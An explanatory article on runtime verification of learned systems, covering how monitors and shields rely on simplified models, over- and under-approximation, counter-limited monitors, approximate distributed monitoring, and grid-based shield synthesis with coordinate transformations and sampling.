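# Abstraction and model simplification in the runtime verification of learned systems

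## What a runtime monitor decides and why it works from a simpler model

Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour while the system runs, using a program called a runtime monitor that observes the system and gives a verdict on what it does. The system may be a learned one, such as a flight controller trained by trial and error, a neural network that classifies camera images, or a language-model agent that sends emails and edits files. Nobody wrote down the rules by which such systems act, and usually nobody can work them out after training, which makes checking the systems during operation appealing. But a monitor that must give its verdict before a drone reaches a wall does not have time to model the drone, the air and the buildings in full detail. It uses a simplified model instead, and its verdict can be wrong because of details that model leaves out.

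### One run, or all of them

Classical formal verification happens before deployment and aims to prove that no possible run of a system violates its specification. A runtime monitor checks only whether the current run satisfies the specification. Henzinger and Saraç (2021) draw this contrast in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*. Checking a single run is easier. For a lift with ten buttons, a proof has to cover every order in which passengers might press them, whereas a monitor needs only the order in which they actually press them.

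Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, gives the usual reason for checking a system as it runs instead of proving it correct before deployment. As software grows, the number of states it can be in multiplies so fast that the proof becomes exponentially harder, a problem called state explosion. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, add a reason that applies to learned systems. They point out that nobody knows a learning system's behaviour in advance and that the system often acts partly at random, so engineers could not verify it upfront even if it happened to be safe.

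A monitor sees only the beginning of a run that may go on indefinitely, so besides "satisfied" and "violated" it needs the verdict "don't know yet". Safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens, are best suited to this kind of monitoring. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) characterises them by the fact that every violation shows up in a finite stretch of behaviour. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property. So is "every request gets an answer within five time units", because a single late answer violates it. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because however long the drone has wandered, it might still arrive. A monitor can report a violation of a safety property as soon as it occurs and never has to retract the verdict, but the absence of violations so far generally proves nothing about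 the rest of the run.

### From a verdict to a veto

A monitor in the narrow sense only reports, while an enforcer can also block, replace or delay an action. Cassar describes an enforcer as a proxy wrapped around the system that can suppress an action or insert one of its own. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, likewise says that enforcement also controls whether an operation goes ahead. The literature on learned systems has several names for enforcers, mostly based on what they protect. A shield uses a model and a safety rule to compute which actions leave it possible to stay safe, and allows only those. A safety filter does similar work for continuous control, replacing a risky steering or thrust command with a safe one, usually one close by. A gate stands between a software agent and its tools and allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes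 effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) discusses which policies a gate can enforce, citing Schneider's result from 2000 that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A gate shows most clearly how a monitor's decision depends on a model. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the cycle. The monitor keeps a state $s_k$, a summary of the parts of the agent's environment that matter to the policy. When the agent proposes a tool call $t_k$, the monitor suspends it and computes the state that would follow, $s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$, where the transition function $\Delta$ is the model of what tool calls do. A policy then maps the predicted state to Allow or Block. If deleting a certain folder also deletes the only backup, but $\Delta$ has no entry for backups, the monitor will apply the policy correctly to a predicted state that differs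 from the one the deletion would produce.

Monitors for physical systems need to look more than one step ahead. Most monitors look only at the trace of events so far, according to the 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, and classical enforcers step in only when that trace is about to break the rule. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall has not broken any rule yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A shield therefore allows an action only if the system will still have a way to stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does. Engineers can check this by solving a game between the system and its environment. An action can fail this test even if the collision would come much later. The enforcer usually has to apply the test immediately, because events continue while it computes.

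### Four outcomes

Every decision of an enforcer about an action then falls into one of four boxes.

| | The action is safe in reality | The action is unsafe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer allows it | correct allow | miss |
| The enforcer blocks it | false block | correct block |

An enforcer is sound if it never lets the safety rule be broken, given its stated assumptions. An enforcer that blocks everything is sound, so permissiveness also matters. An enforcer is permissive if it blocks few safe actions, and more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. The maximally permissive enforcer allows every action that does not lead to a violation. Cassar uses a related term, transparency, for enforcers that leave a well-behaved system alone.

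False blocks are harder to count than misses that end in a crash. A false block looks the same as a correct one in the log, because the blocked action never took place. Estimating how many blocks were false requires a simulation or a better model, with detail that the enforcer's model left out.

### How a simpler model goes wrong, and in which direction

Models are simplified mainly by abstraction, which maps many different real states to one abstract state. For example, a grid laid over a city treats every position inside a cell as the same position. Some of the detail lost this way is irrelevant to safety. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues (2025), the model can leave out the air temperature and the location of the delivery address without any effect on collisions. When the lost detail does affect safety, the direction of the resulting error matters more than its size.

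For example, an enforcer might have to decide whether a drone may hover beside a wall. Gusts push the drone towards the wall by up to one metre in the open street and up to three metres at the street corner. The drone hits the wall if a gust pushes it at least as far as its distance from the wall. Otherwise, it can always fly clear. To save effort, the enforcer's designers use a single value for the strongest gust at every location.

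| Strongest gust in the model | Hovering 2 m from the wall in the open street (safe) | Hovering 3 m from the wall at the corner (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m everywhere | false block | correct block |
| 1 m everywhere | correct allow | miss |
| 2 m everywhere | false block | miss |
| 1 m in the street, 3 m at the corner | correct allow | correct block |

With a figure of three metres, the model is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every behaviour of the real system and some that cannot occur. The enforcer blocks an action whenever any modelled behaviour ends in a collision, so it blocks every action that could lead to a real one. It also blocks some safe actions in the open street because the model includes gusts that cannot occur there. With a figure of one metre, the model is an under-approximation. It omits some behaviours of the real system, so the enforcer can allow an action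 that leads to a collision missing from the model.

The figure of two metres is the instructive one. It looks like a compromise, and it produces both errors, because it exaggerates the wind in the street and understates it at the corner. A real model has hundreds of such simplifications, each with its own direction, and there is no reason why they should all lean the same way. The word "conservative" therefore describes a whole model only if somebody has checked every one of them. (A trap in the vocabulary: over-approximating what the environment can do amounts to under-approximating the set of safe actions, so authors may describe the same cautious design by either term.)

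Sensor faults are a less artificial example. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) write that a model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, while one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. Their approach assigns each fault a probability and accepts an action if the remaining risk stays below a threshold. This blocks fewer actions but gives up the absolute guarantee, and what counts as safe then depends partly on the threshold the designers choose.

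The same article states that "the guarantees provided by the shield are always relative to the world model." A shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but not that the camera software recognised the other aircraft or that the model's builders marked the right states. The clause "given its stated assumptions" is therefore essential to the definition of soundness. In the example, an enforcer with the one-metre figure could be correctly proved sound, but only relative to a world without strong gusts. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues reports that, across the field, abstractions reduce computation but can make the protected system more conservative or be incorrect for complex applications.

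### Paying before and paying during

The last row of the table shows that a model with a separate wind figure for each place makes neither error. Designers do not always use such a model because it requires measuring the wind in each place.

Monitoring requires computation, memory, data and expert work and adds delay, and it matters whether these demands arise when engineers build the monitor or while it runs. A shield that engineers compute in advance must store a verdict on every action in every reachable state. According to the 2022 survey, this requires long computations and huge databases in large environments, and is impossible in environments that change or are not fully known. Using the finished shield takes little more than a lookup. The survey also describes a shield that runs between the agent's decisions and analyses only the next few steps. This shield needs no database, but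 its analysis is not guaranteed to finish in time, and Könighofer and colleagues consider it suitable only where the agent can wait for an answer without harm.

Simplifications that make a model easier to build tend to cause errors when the monitor runs. According to the 2025 article, designers who lack the data to estimate probabilities may adopt a worst-case model, which treats improbable and likely events alike and may therefore be overly conservative. The missing data then lead the monitor to block safe actions. More computing power does not remove the problem either. The article reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may demand far more.

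### Counting with too few counters

In most practical cases, monitors use so many simplifications at once that nobody can tell how much precision each one loses. Henzinger and Saraç study a setting simple enough that they can prove how precision trades off against resources. Their monitor observes a server, where each event is a request, an acknowledgement, or something else. It must report the longest response time so far, measured as the number of events that pass before a request is acknowledged. The only resource is the number of counters. Each counter holds a whole number that the monitor can increase by one, reset to zero, or compare with the number in another counter.

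For one type of request, the monitor needs only two counters, $x$ and $y$, to report the longest wait so far exactly at every moment, however long the run. The counter $y$ holds the longest wait and is always the output. The counter $x$ times the current request as long as it is below $y$. If $x$ reaches $y$, the monitor resets $x$ and continues counting in $y$. Suppose the server takes three events to answer the first request, two to answer the second, and five to answer the third. During the first wait, $y$ rises from 0 to 3. During the second, $x$ reaches 2 and then returns to 0. During the third, $x$ reaches 3, which equals $y$, so the monitor resets $x$ and counts the remaining two events in $y$, which ends at 5.

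Suppose the server handles two types of request, such as reads and writes, and the monitor must report the longest response time of each. Two copies of the same device can do this with four counters, and Henzinger and Saraç prove that three cannot do it exactly. With three counters, the monitor can keep one record for reads and one for writes and use the third as a shared stopwatch that times the read whenever a read and a write are waiting together. The record for reads stays exact. A write that waits for twelve events while a read comes and goes is recorded with a shorter time, so the figure for writes can be too low but never too high. An enforcer that relied on this figure to uphold the rule "no write waits longer than ten events" would miss this violation.

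With only two counters, the designer can still choose whether the monitor's estimate errs low or high. One design stores a response time that both reads and writes have reached, which is a lower bound on the longest response time for each. Another, for servers that never have two requests open at once, uses the same amount of memory to store the longest response time of either type. If reads are slower, that number is too high for writes, and an enforcer that used it would block too much.

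Assumptions about the system can also reduce the number of counters a monitor needs. If the server never has two requests open at once, three counters are enough for an exact result on both types, because the shared stopwatch only has to time one request at a time. In general, $k$ types of request take $2k$ counters without that assumption and $k+1$ with it. If two requests do overlap, the monitor with three counters may produce wrong numbers, and nothing in the format of its output will show the error.

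To compare such monitors Henzinger and Saraç define precision over all possible runs. Take two monitors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, that both estimate a quantity from below. Then $v_1$ is more precise than $v_2$ if on every infinite run $f$

$$\limsup v_2(f) \le \limsup v_1(f),$$

and on at least one run the inequality is strict. The limit superior is a way of reading off a long-run estimate even if the monitor's output fluctuates; for a monitor whose output never falls, it is the value towards which the output climbs. For estimates from above the order is reversed. The definition resembles the one for permissiveness, and like it leaves some pairs unranked. If the task is to notice whether any of the events a, b or c ever occurs, a monitor that looks for a and b and a monitor that looks for b and c are each better on some runs, and neither is more precise.

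With this definition they can ask whether more memory always helps. For response times, it does when a monitor has no counters, only a fixed number of internal states. Such a monitor can count up to some limit and under-reports everything beyond it, and each additional state raises the limit by one. For monitors with counters, they prove the stronger result that there is a quantity no finite number of counters can track exactly, yet for any monitor with $k$ counters there is a more precise one with $k+1$. Their example uses a stream of whole numbers in which, at every moment, 1 must have appeared at least as often as 2, 2 at least as often as 3, and so on. The quantity is the point at which this rule first fails. Each comparison between neighbouring numbers needs its own counter, and there are infinitely many comparisons, so adding a counter always lets the monitor detect failures that it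 could not distinguish before.

This means that for some monitoring problems, however large the model, a larger one can do better. The theorem doesn't establish how much an extra counter helps, because the definition requires improvement on only one run, which a real server may never produce. The theorem also applies only to monitors that report, and Henzinger and Saraç leave the corresponding question for shields to future work.

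### When the monitor may answer "don't know"

An approximate monitor can withhold an answer rather than give a wrong one. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit of doing so for groups of machines, such as drone swarms, that have no common clock. The local clocks agree only to within a known margin, so if two drones change course at nearly the same moment, the records do not show which changed first. An exact monitor checks every order of events compatible with the records. It returns "true" if the rule holds in all of them, "false" if it fails in all of them, and "?" otherwise. The number of possible orders grows very quickly, and the exact method, which uses a general constraint solver, is slow.

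The approximate monitor cuts the recording into segments and lists what each signal might have done in each segment, without checking that the entries for different segments fit together. The result is an over-approximation, a set of histories that includes every real possibility and some spurious ones, such as one in which a signal that rose once rises twice. If the rule holds in every history in this set, it holds in every real possibility, and the same reasoning applies if it fails in all of them, so a definite verdict is still correct. However, the spurious histories can make the monitor return "?" where an exact monitor would reach a definite verdict.

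On randomly generated recordings, the approximate monitor ran between 2,320 and 397,000 times as fast as the exact one when the exact one finished within the time limit. The gap is partly due to implementation, because the approximate monitor is compiled C++ and the exact one is Python with a solver. Bonakdarpour and colleagues also acknowledge that their adaptation slowed the exact method down. The approximate monitor sometimes returned "?" where the exact one gave a definite verdict, and how often this happened depended heavily on the rule. For three rules without deadlines, at most 15% of the recordings in any configuration lost their definite verdict; for a fourth, up to 43% did. Many of the recordings tested were easy because the values at the beginning or end were enough to determine the verdict. Among the rest, about half lost their definite verdict under each of the four rules.

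The approximate monitor did worse on rules with a deadline, of the form "whenever p happens, q follows within one time unit". It returned "?" (undecided) in 7% of cases where the rule held and in 68.9% of cases where it was broken. An enforcer cannot return "?" and must allow, block, or at best delay. If it allowed undecided cases, it would miss more than two thirds of the violations that the exact method identifies, even though the monitor never gave a wrong answer. Blocking them instead would produce a false block every time the monitor needlessly returned "?" on a safe case.

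A natural remedy is to run the fast monitor on every recording and the exact one only on those marked "?". This loses no precision, but it saves less time than the monitors' speeds suggest, because the fast monitor mostly decides recordings that the exact monitor can also check quickly. Bonakdarpour and colleagues estimate a saving of 21.4% of the total time. The fast monitor was undecided on only 32.9% of the recordings, but these accounted for 78.6% of the exact monitor's running time.

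A coarser approximation is not always less accurate. For a set of water tanks with the rule that the sum of the pressures stays above a threshold, the approximate method in its plain form took up to 50 seconds and in one configuration was slower than the exact method. A much coarser version, which keeps only the lowest and highest value each signal might take in a segment, took less than ten microseconds. It is just as accurate for this rule, because adding the signals' lowest and highest values gives the lowest and highest possible sums. This simplification does not work for the swarm of drones, where the rule concerns the distance between them, because two drones can be closest when their coordinates are in the middle of their ranges. The monitor there had to keep every value each coordinate might take, and its fastest version took up to 15.8 milliseconds.

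## Shields computed on a grid of states

To build a shield, a designer has to solve a game between the system and its environment. A computer can in principle go through every state of a game that has finitely many, such as chess, but a satellite or a pendulum has infinitely many states because its position and speed vary continuously. Designers most often handle this by dividing the state space into finitely many rectangular cells and treating all states in a cell as the same. A grid is about the simplest abstraction, so one can trace exactly how it causes a shield to block safe actions and, if engineers leave the model incomplete, to allow unsafe ones.

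### A game played on cells

In the game defined in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024), the controller chooses an action $a$ from a finite set at regular intervals. The function $\delta(s,a)$ gives all the states the system may be in at the end of the interval if it started in state $s$. There can be several, because wind or friction may vary. A grid $\mathcal{G}$ divides the states into cells. The model has a transition from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ under action $a$, written $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$, if the action can take at least one state in $C$ to a state in $C'$. The model is an over-approximation because it includes this transition even if almost all the other states in $C$ end up somewhere else.

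In the game, the controller picks an action and an opponent picks any cell that action can lead to. The opponent stands for everything the model does not determine, including the wind and the exact position within the cell. The controller loses if the game reaches a cell that is not entirely inside the set $\varphi$ of safe states.

A computer solves this game by repeated removal. It starts with all the cells that lie entirely inside $\varphi$. Then it removes every cell in which each available action can lead to a cell outside the remaining set. This may deprive other cells of their last safe action, so the computer goes through the remaining cells again, and stops when a pass removes nothing. What remains is the largest set $\mathcal{C}_\varphi$ that satisfies

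$$\mathcal{C}_\varphi = \lfloor\varphi\rfloor_{\mathcal{G}} \cap \{C \in \mathcal{G} \mid \exists a\ \forall C':\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \implies C' \in \mathcal{C}_\varphi\},$$

where $\lfloor\varphi\rfloor_{\mathcal{G}}$ stands for the cells entirely inside $\varphi$. This is a fixpoint equation, meaning that applying the right-hand side to the solution gives the same set back. In words, a cell is safe if it lies inside $\varphi$ and has some action that can only lead to safe cells. In each safe cell, the shield allows exactly the actions of this kind.

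The shield is sound. Suppose the system is in a safe cell and takes an allowed action. The model has a transition to whichever cell the system reaches, because the definition includes every cell that any state can reach. The shield allows only actions whose transitions all end in safe cells, so the new cell is safe too. It therefore also has an allowed action, and the same argument applies at every later step. The shield is also the most permissive one on this grid, because after any action it blocks, the opponent can force a violation in the game, although no real system may be able to produce that violation.

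The proof covers only the moments at which the controller acts. For grid-based controllers in general, *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) guarantees the rule at the sampling instants and assumes that a trajectory leaves no "holes" between one cell it visits and the next. If a drone crosses several cells in one interval, there could be a thin wall in a cell it crosses between sampling instants.

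### A rotating point that no cell can hold

Brorholt and colleagues show how badly a grid can fit a system with a point that moves clockwise around the origin of a map. The map runs from −2 to 2 in both directions. There is only one action, which does nothing. The interval is 1.2 time units, during which the point turns by 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees, so that

$$\delta(x,y) \approx (0.36x + 0.93y,\ -0.93x + 0.36y).$$

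Suppose a disc-shaped obstacle is centred at the origin and fits inside the four cells that meet there. A point that starts outside the disc stays at the same distance from the origin, so it never hits the obstacle. A perfect shield would mark only the disc unsafe.

With cells of width 1, the map has sixteen cells. The four in the middle overlap the obstacle and are unsafe from the start. Eight more lie along the edges of the map, between the corners. One of these, with $x$ from 1 to 2 and $y$ from 0 to 1, contains the point (1, 0), which moves to (0.36, −0.93), in one of the middle cells, so the computer removes the whole edge cell. Each of the other seven edge cells also contains a point that moves to the middle, so the first pass removes all eight. In the top right corner cell, the point (1, 1) moves to (1.29, −0.57), which lies in an edge cell that the first pass removed. The other three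 corner cells also contain points that move to removed cells, so the second pass removes all four corners and no safe cell is left.

The real point that starts at (1, 1) always stays 1.41 units from the centre. After its first move, the model records only that it is somewhere in the cell with $x$ from 1 to 2 and $y$ from −1 to 0. The opponent may continue from any state in that cell, including (1, −0.1), which is barely one unit from the centre and moves to a middle cell in the next step. So the game contains a path that spirals inwards, although every real path is a circle. Each of the path's two steps is possible for some real point, but no single point could take both.

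Brorholt and colleagues remark that a finer grid might still leave some safe cells here, because the rule applies only at the end of each interval. That seems too hopeful for this rotation if the model includes every transition. A group of safe cells would have to land on itself each time it turned by 1.2 radians. This angle is not a rational fraction of a full circle, so repeated turns would bring any point in the group close to every position at the same distance from the centre. The group would therefore have to form a circular ring, which is impossible with rectangular cells.

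Smaller cells help in most systems. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) describes how, as the cells shrink, an abstraction gets closer to the real system and its shield becomes less conservative. But halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by four in two dimensions and by sixty-four in six. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) still lists this state explosion as a limitation of its method, which builds a shield from recorded data and handles only a few continuous dimensions. For some systems, designers can at least estimate how much permissiveness they lose by using a grid. The method in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) produces a safe controller and an estimate of its distance from the most permissive one.

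Changing to polar coordinates solves the problem of the rotating point without smaller cells. A state then consists of an angle $\theta$ and a distance $r$ from the centre, and a cell is a piece of a ring. As the point turns, $\theta$ changes and $r$ stays the same, so no cell leads to a cell in a different ring. The cells in rings that overlap the obstacle are unsafe from the start, and no other cell ever becomes unsafe. If the boundary between two rings coincides with the edge of the obstacle, the shield is perfect. Otherwise, the only safe states it treats as unsafe are those in the part of one ring that lies outside the obstacle.

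### Choosing coordinates that fit the motion

To use a grid in new coordinates, a designer needs a function $f$ that converts ordinary states into new ones and a way to convert them back. The computer takes a cell in the new coordinates, finds all the ordinary states that belong to it, applies $\delta$ to them, and converts the results:

$$\delta_T(t,a) = f(\delta(f^{-1}(t),a)).$$

Brorholt and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is sound for any $f$. Even if $f$ merges several ordinary states into one, the computer checks all of them when it converts back. A poor choice of coordinates can therefore cause false blocks but not misses.

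The idea was tested on three simulated systems. In the first, a satellite moves around the centre of a map and can drift inwards or outwards by one per cent of its distance from the centre per interval. It must avoid several round obstacles and stay within two units of the centre. In the second, a player keeps a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards, which works only while the ball is at least four metres above the ground. In the third, the shield must keep a pole balanced on a cart within about 12 degrees of upright by pushing the cart left or right.

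| System | Grid in ordinary coordinates | Grid in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 cells, 2 min 41 s | 27,300 cells, 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 cells, 19 min | 650 cells, 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 900 cells, 0.5 s | 400 cells, 0.2 s |

For the satellite they again used polar coordinates. In ordinary coordinates, even with the fine grid, the shield marked a wide area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although flying straight ahead or outwards is safe there. The cause is probably the same as for the rotating point. Close to the centre, an outward push of one per cent of the distance from the centre is smaller than the width of a cell, so it cannot make up for the uncertainty about where in the cell the satellite is. In polar coordinates the unsafe area matched the obstacle closely.

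They replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, $E = mgp + \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is the mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $p$ the height and $v$ the velocity. This energy changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. The shield must also check whether the ball is high enough to hit. Energy alone is not enough for this, but energy and velocity together determine the height.

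A grid over energy and height makes every cell unsafe, so the shield is still sound but useless. Energy and height determine the square of the velocity but not its sign, so a rising ball and a falling one at the same height and speed share a cell. In the game, the opponent can use this to keep the ball away from the player. When the ball has bounced and is rising through two metres, the opponent can replace it with the falling ball in the same cell. That ball bounces again and loses more speed, and the opponent can repeat the switch until the ball lies still. The player cannot prevent this with a hit, because the ball never gets above four metres.

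The reported time saving for the ball is probably too large. The 19 minutes come from an earlier article, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), which used a grid of 3.6 million cells. In that article, a grid of 900,000 cells took 2 minutes and 14 seconds, so 520,000 cells should take less. The new coordinates would then make the computation about a hundred times as fast, rather than the nearly nine hundred times that the table implies. The comparison of cell counts is also inexact, because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grids by eye so that plots of the two shields looked similar.

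Both transformations exploit a quantity that stays constant, and finding it requires knowledge of the physics. For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no such quantity, so they derived the coordinates from a failed attempt to compute a shield. In ordinary coordinates, a grid of 30 by 30 cells yields a shield, while on a grid of 20 by 20 every cell becomes unsafe. They ran the removal on the coarser grid for only three steps, before the errors had spread everywhere. The result guarantees safety only for those three steps, but it shows roughly where the boundary between safe and unsafe states runs. They fitted a cubic curve along the middle of the safe region, measured the pole's angular velocity from this curve instead of from zero, and obtained a working shield with 20 by 20 cells. The method is promising because it needs no insight into the system. However, a grid of 900 cells already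 required little computation, and the example doesn't show whether a failed attempt is as informative in ten dimensions.

Agents also learned better under the new shields. Brorholt and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards or penalties) while the shield restricted which actions they could take. The satellite is rewarded for each destination it reaches, the player is penalized for each hit, and the cart is penalized for straying too far from its starting position.

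| Result over 1,000 runs | No shield | Shield in ordinary coordinates | Shield in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (higher is better) | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball (lower is better) | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Pole on a cart (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The satellite did worse with the ordinary shield than with no shield, which is consistent with the shield blocking safe routes near the centre. But an unshielded satellite can also take short cuts through obstacles, so the difference does not measure false blocks alone. For the ball, the difference between the shields is small, and without a figure for the variation between training runs, it may be due to chance. The agents in the table learned in ordinary coordinates. Among agents that learned in the new coordinates, the new shield again did best for the satellite and the ball, and all the cart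 agents avoided the penalty completely.

How much a shield reduces performance also depends on when it is introduced. In their 2023 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues trained a car to follow another as closely as possible. The average cost was 11,371 when they added the shield after training and 6,912 when it was active during training, because the agent had learned to do well with the allowed actions. Tuning the shield's choice of replacement actions after training reduced the cost by at most 5.3%.

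### Transitions that sampling misses

The soundness proof requires the model to contain every transition. To determine whether an action leads from one cell to another, a computer must reason about infinitely many states. For the bouncing ball, the question can be written as a formula about real numbers. An algorithm can decide such a formula, but it may take doubly exponential time. If the equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, the question becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

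Brorholt and colleagues therefore used simulation. They placed $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulated each point for one interval, and recorded a transition from the cell to every cell where a simulation ended. For random events, they sampled the possible outcomes in the same systematic way or used the worst one, such as the bounce in which the ball loses the most speed. Every transition found this way is real, but others may be missing, so the list is an under-approximation and the shield is no longer certain to be sound.

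The rotating point shows how this happens. In the cell with $x$ and $y$ both from 0 to 1, setting $n = 2$ places the samples at the four corners. They move to (0, 0), (0.36, −0.93), (0.93, 0.36) and (1.29, −0.57). None of these is in the cell with $x$ from 1 to 2 and $y$ from 0 to 1, so the model contains no transition to that cell. But the point (0.3, 0.99) moves to (1.03, 0.08), which is in it. With four samples per dimension, one sample starts close to (0.33, 1) and moves to about (1.05, 0.05), which adds the missing transition to the model.

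The 2023 experiments with the ball compared sampling with JuliaReach, a program that calculates a set guaranteed to contain all reachable states. To test the shields built from samples, Brorholt and colleagues let an agent choose actions at random under each shield for a million episodes. A trained agent would have been a weaker test, because it might have avoided danger even without a shield.

| Cell width | How the transitions were found | Time | Result |
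|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 2 samples per dimension | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state marked unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | sound shield |

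An extra 24 seconds of simulation was enough to turn a shield that failed the test into one that passed. A proof took 41 hours and required both the finer grid and the shorter time step. With cells of width 0.02, JuliaReach could not establish that any shield exists. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that JuliaReach's over-approximation may be the cause. This is plausible, because sampling still produced a shield on this grid with as many as 16 samples per dimension.

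A test with random actions gives little evidence about rare states, and a trained agent may visit such states often if they yield high reward. Brorholt and colleagues therefore claim only statistical safety. They argue that sampling works well in practice because a few samples find nearly all transitions and because the grid's over-approximation makes the shield robust against small gaps. In a separate check of 100 million random moves of the ball, three samples per dimension were enough for the model to predict over 99% of the moves on all but the coarsest grids.

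Their results for a voltage converter show a problem with the second argument. On a coarse grid, two samples per dimension gave a shield that passed the test. With three or four samples, the more complete model marked the starting state unsafe, and no usable shield remained. The grid adds transitions that cannot occur, while sampling omits some that can, and here the omissions seem to have offset the additions. The shield with two samples may well be safe, but the proof cannot establish that, and a designer who improves the coarse model by adding samples loses the shield. On finer grids, shields with two, three and four samples all passed.

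In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) also build an abstraction from sampled trajectories, but they derive a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, a statistical bound on the chance that the abstraction leaves out behaviour of the real system. This guarantee falls between a proof and a test, and it does not require an exact model of the dynamics.

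### What the designer leaves off the grid

The shield for the pole uses only the pole's angle and angular velocity. It ignores the cart's position and velocity, which is harmless because neither appears in the equations for the pole. Leaving them out reduces the grid from four dimensions to two, which saves far more than any change of coordinates. Designers therefore omit every variable they can, and they have to judge correctly which ones are irrelevant.

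*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields by sampling from models written for the verification program Uppaal. Users list the variables that form the grid. When the tool simulates a step, it gives every other variable its value from the model's initial state. For the ball, this is correct for the clock that measures the time until the player's next move, because the clock reads zero whenever the player acts. But if a drone's battery is full in the initial state and its charge is left off the list, the tool would simulate every step with a full battery, and the shield could allow a flight that the drone cannot complete with a half-empty one. Brorholt and colleagues warn that such an omission may make the shield unsound, and they advise users to omit a variable only if it always has the same value when the controller acts or if it merely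 records performance.

The same judgement is necessary without a geometric grid. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe TempestPy, a library that computes shields from finite models, including shields that tolerate a small probability of harm. Its users have to build a model with only the features relevant to safety and write a function that assigns each of the agent's observations to a state of that model. Pranger and Könighofer count the expertise this takes among the main reasons why few researchers in reinforcement learning use shields. They can generate the models automatically for a collection of small grid worlds, but in other environments the work remains. (Some designers leave the choice of features to a neural network and partition the representation it has learned, an approach that comes up again with learned world models.)

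A grid also covers only a limited range of states. In the Coshy experiments, the ball's grid covered heights up to 11 metres and speeds up to 13 metres per second, but a hard hit can make the ball go faster. The tool sends every simulation that leaves the grid to a single extra cell and keeps it there. By default, it then reports an error. The user can instead declare the extra cell safe or unsafe, or let the tool decide by sampling states beyond the edge.

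If the user declares the states outside the grid safe, the shield will permit any action that leads there, including those that end badly, whereas declaring them unsafe makes it block harmless departures too. When Brorholt and colleagues used sampling to decide, the tool tried states such as a ball lying still at a height of 22 metres with a velocity of 26 metres per second. The ball may never be able to reach such a state, but the tool declared the outside unsafe because one unsafe sample is enough. The resulting shield forbade the player to hit a fast ball, even though such a ball is in no danger of stopping.

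Coshy can also miss rare random outcomes. The 2023 method covered random outcomes systematically, which required a separate procedure for each model. Coshy works automatically with any Uppaal model, so it draws outcomes at random and repeats each simulation as many times as the user chooses. For two models with strong randomness, Brorholt and colleagues repeated every simulation twenty times and then saw no violation in 10,000 test runs. For the ball, one simulation per sample was enough to get the same result. At 99% confidence, 10,000 runs without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in 1,900.

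### A fine grid to compute with, a coarse one to store

Once the shield has been computed, most of the grid is redundant, because neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions. Coshy compresses the finished shield by merging neighbouring cells with identical sets of allowed actions into larger rectangles. It stores the result as a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the velocity below 3?". Computing the ball's shield took 218 seconds, and compressing it from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions took another 53 seconds. The voltage converter's shield shrank from 136,800 cells to 571 regions.

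The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, so it uses less memory without losing precision. Brorholt and colleagues note that, for the ball, starting with a coarser grid instead gives a less permissive shield or leaves no safe cell at all. The fine cells are needed to keep errors from building up over many steps of the game, even where the final shield treats thousands of them alike.

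Compression also reduces the size advantage of better coordinates. In the 2024 experiments, the ball's shield in ordinary coordinates had 800 times as many cells as the one based on energy, but as decision trees they had 940 and 49 nodes, a ratio of 19. Either tree would fit easily on a small embedded processor. The main advantage of the new coordinates is the time they save before deployment, which matters more when a shield has to change often.

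A result with no safe cells is harder to deal with than a large one, because the designer cannot tell from it whether the grid is too coarse or the task is impossible. Coshy does not yet explain why it marks a state unsafe, though Brorholt and colleagues would like it to. For shields derived from logical formulas, *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute short sequences of moves by which the environment can force a violation. A similar sequence for a grid could be checked against the real dynamics. For the rotating point, this check would show that the inward spiral is an artefact.

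### When the rule changes on the way

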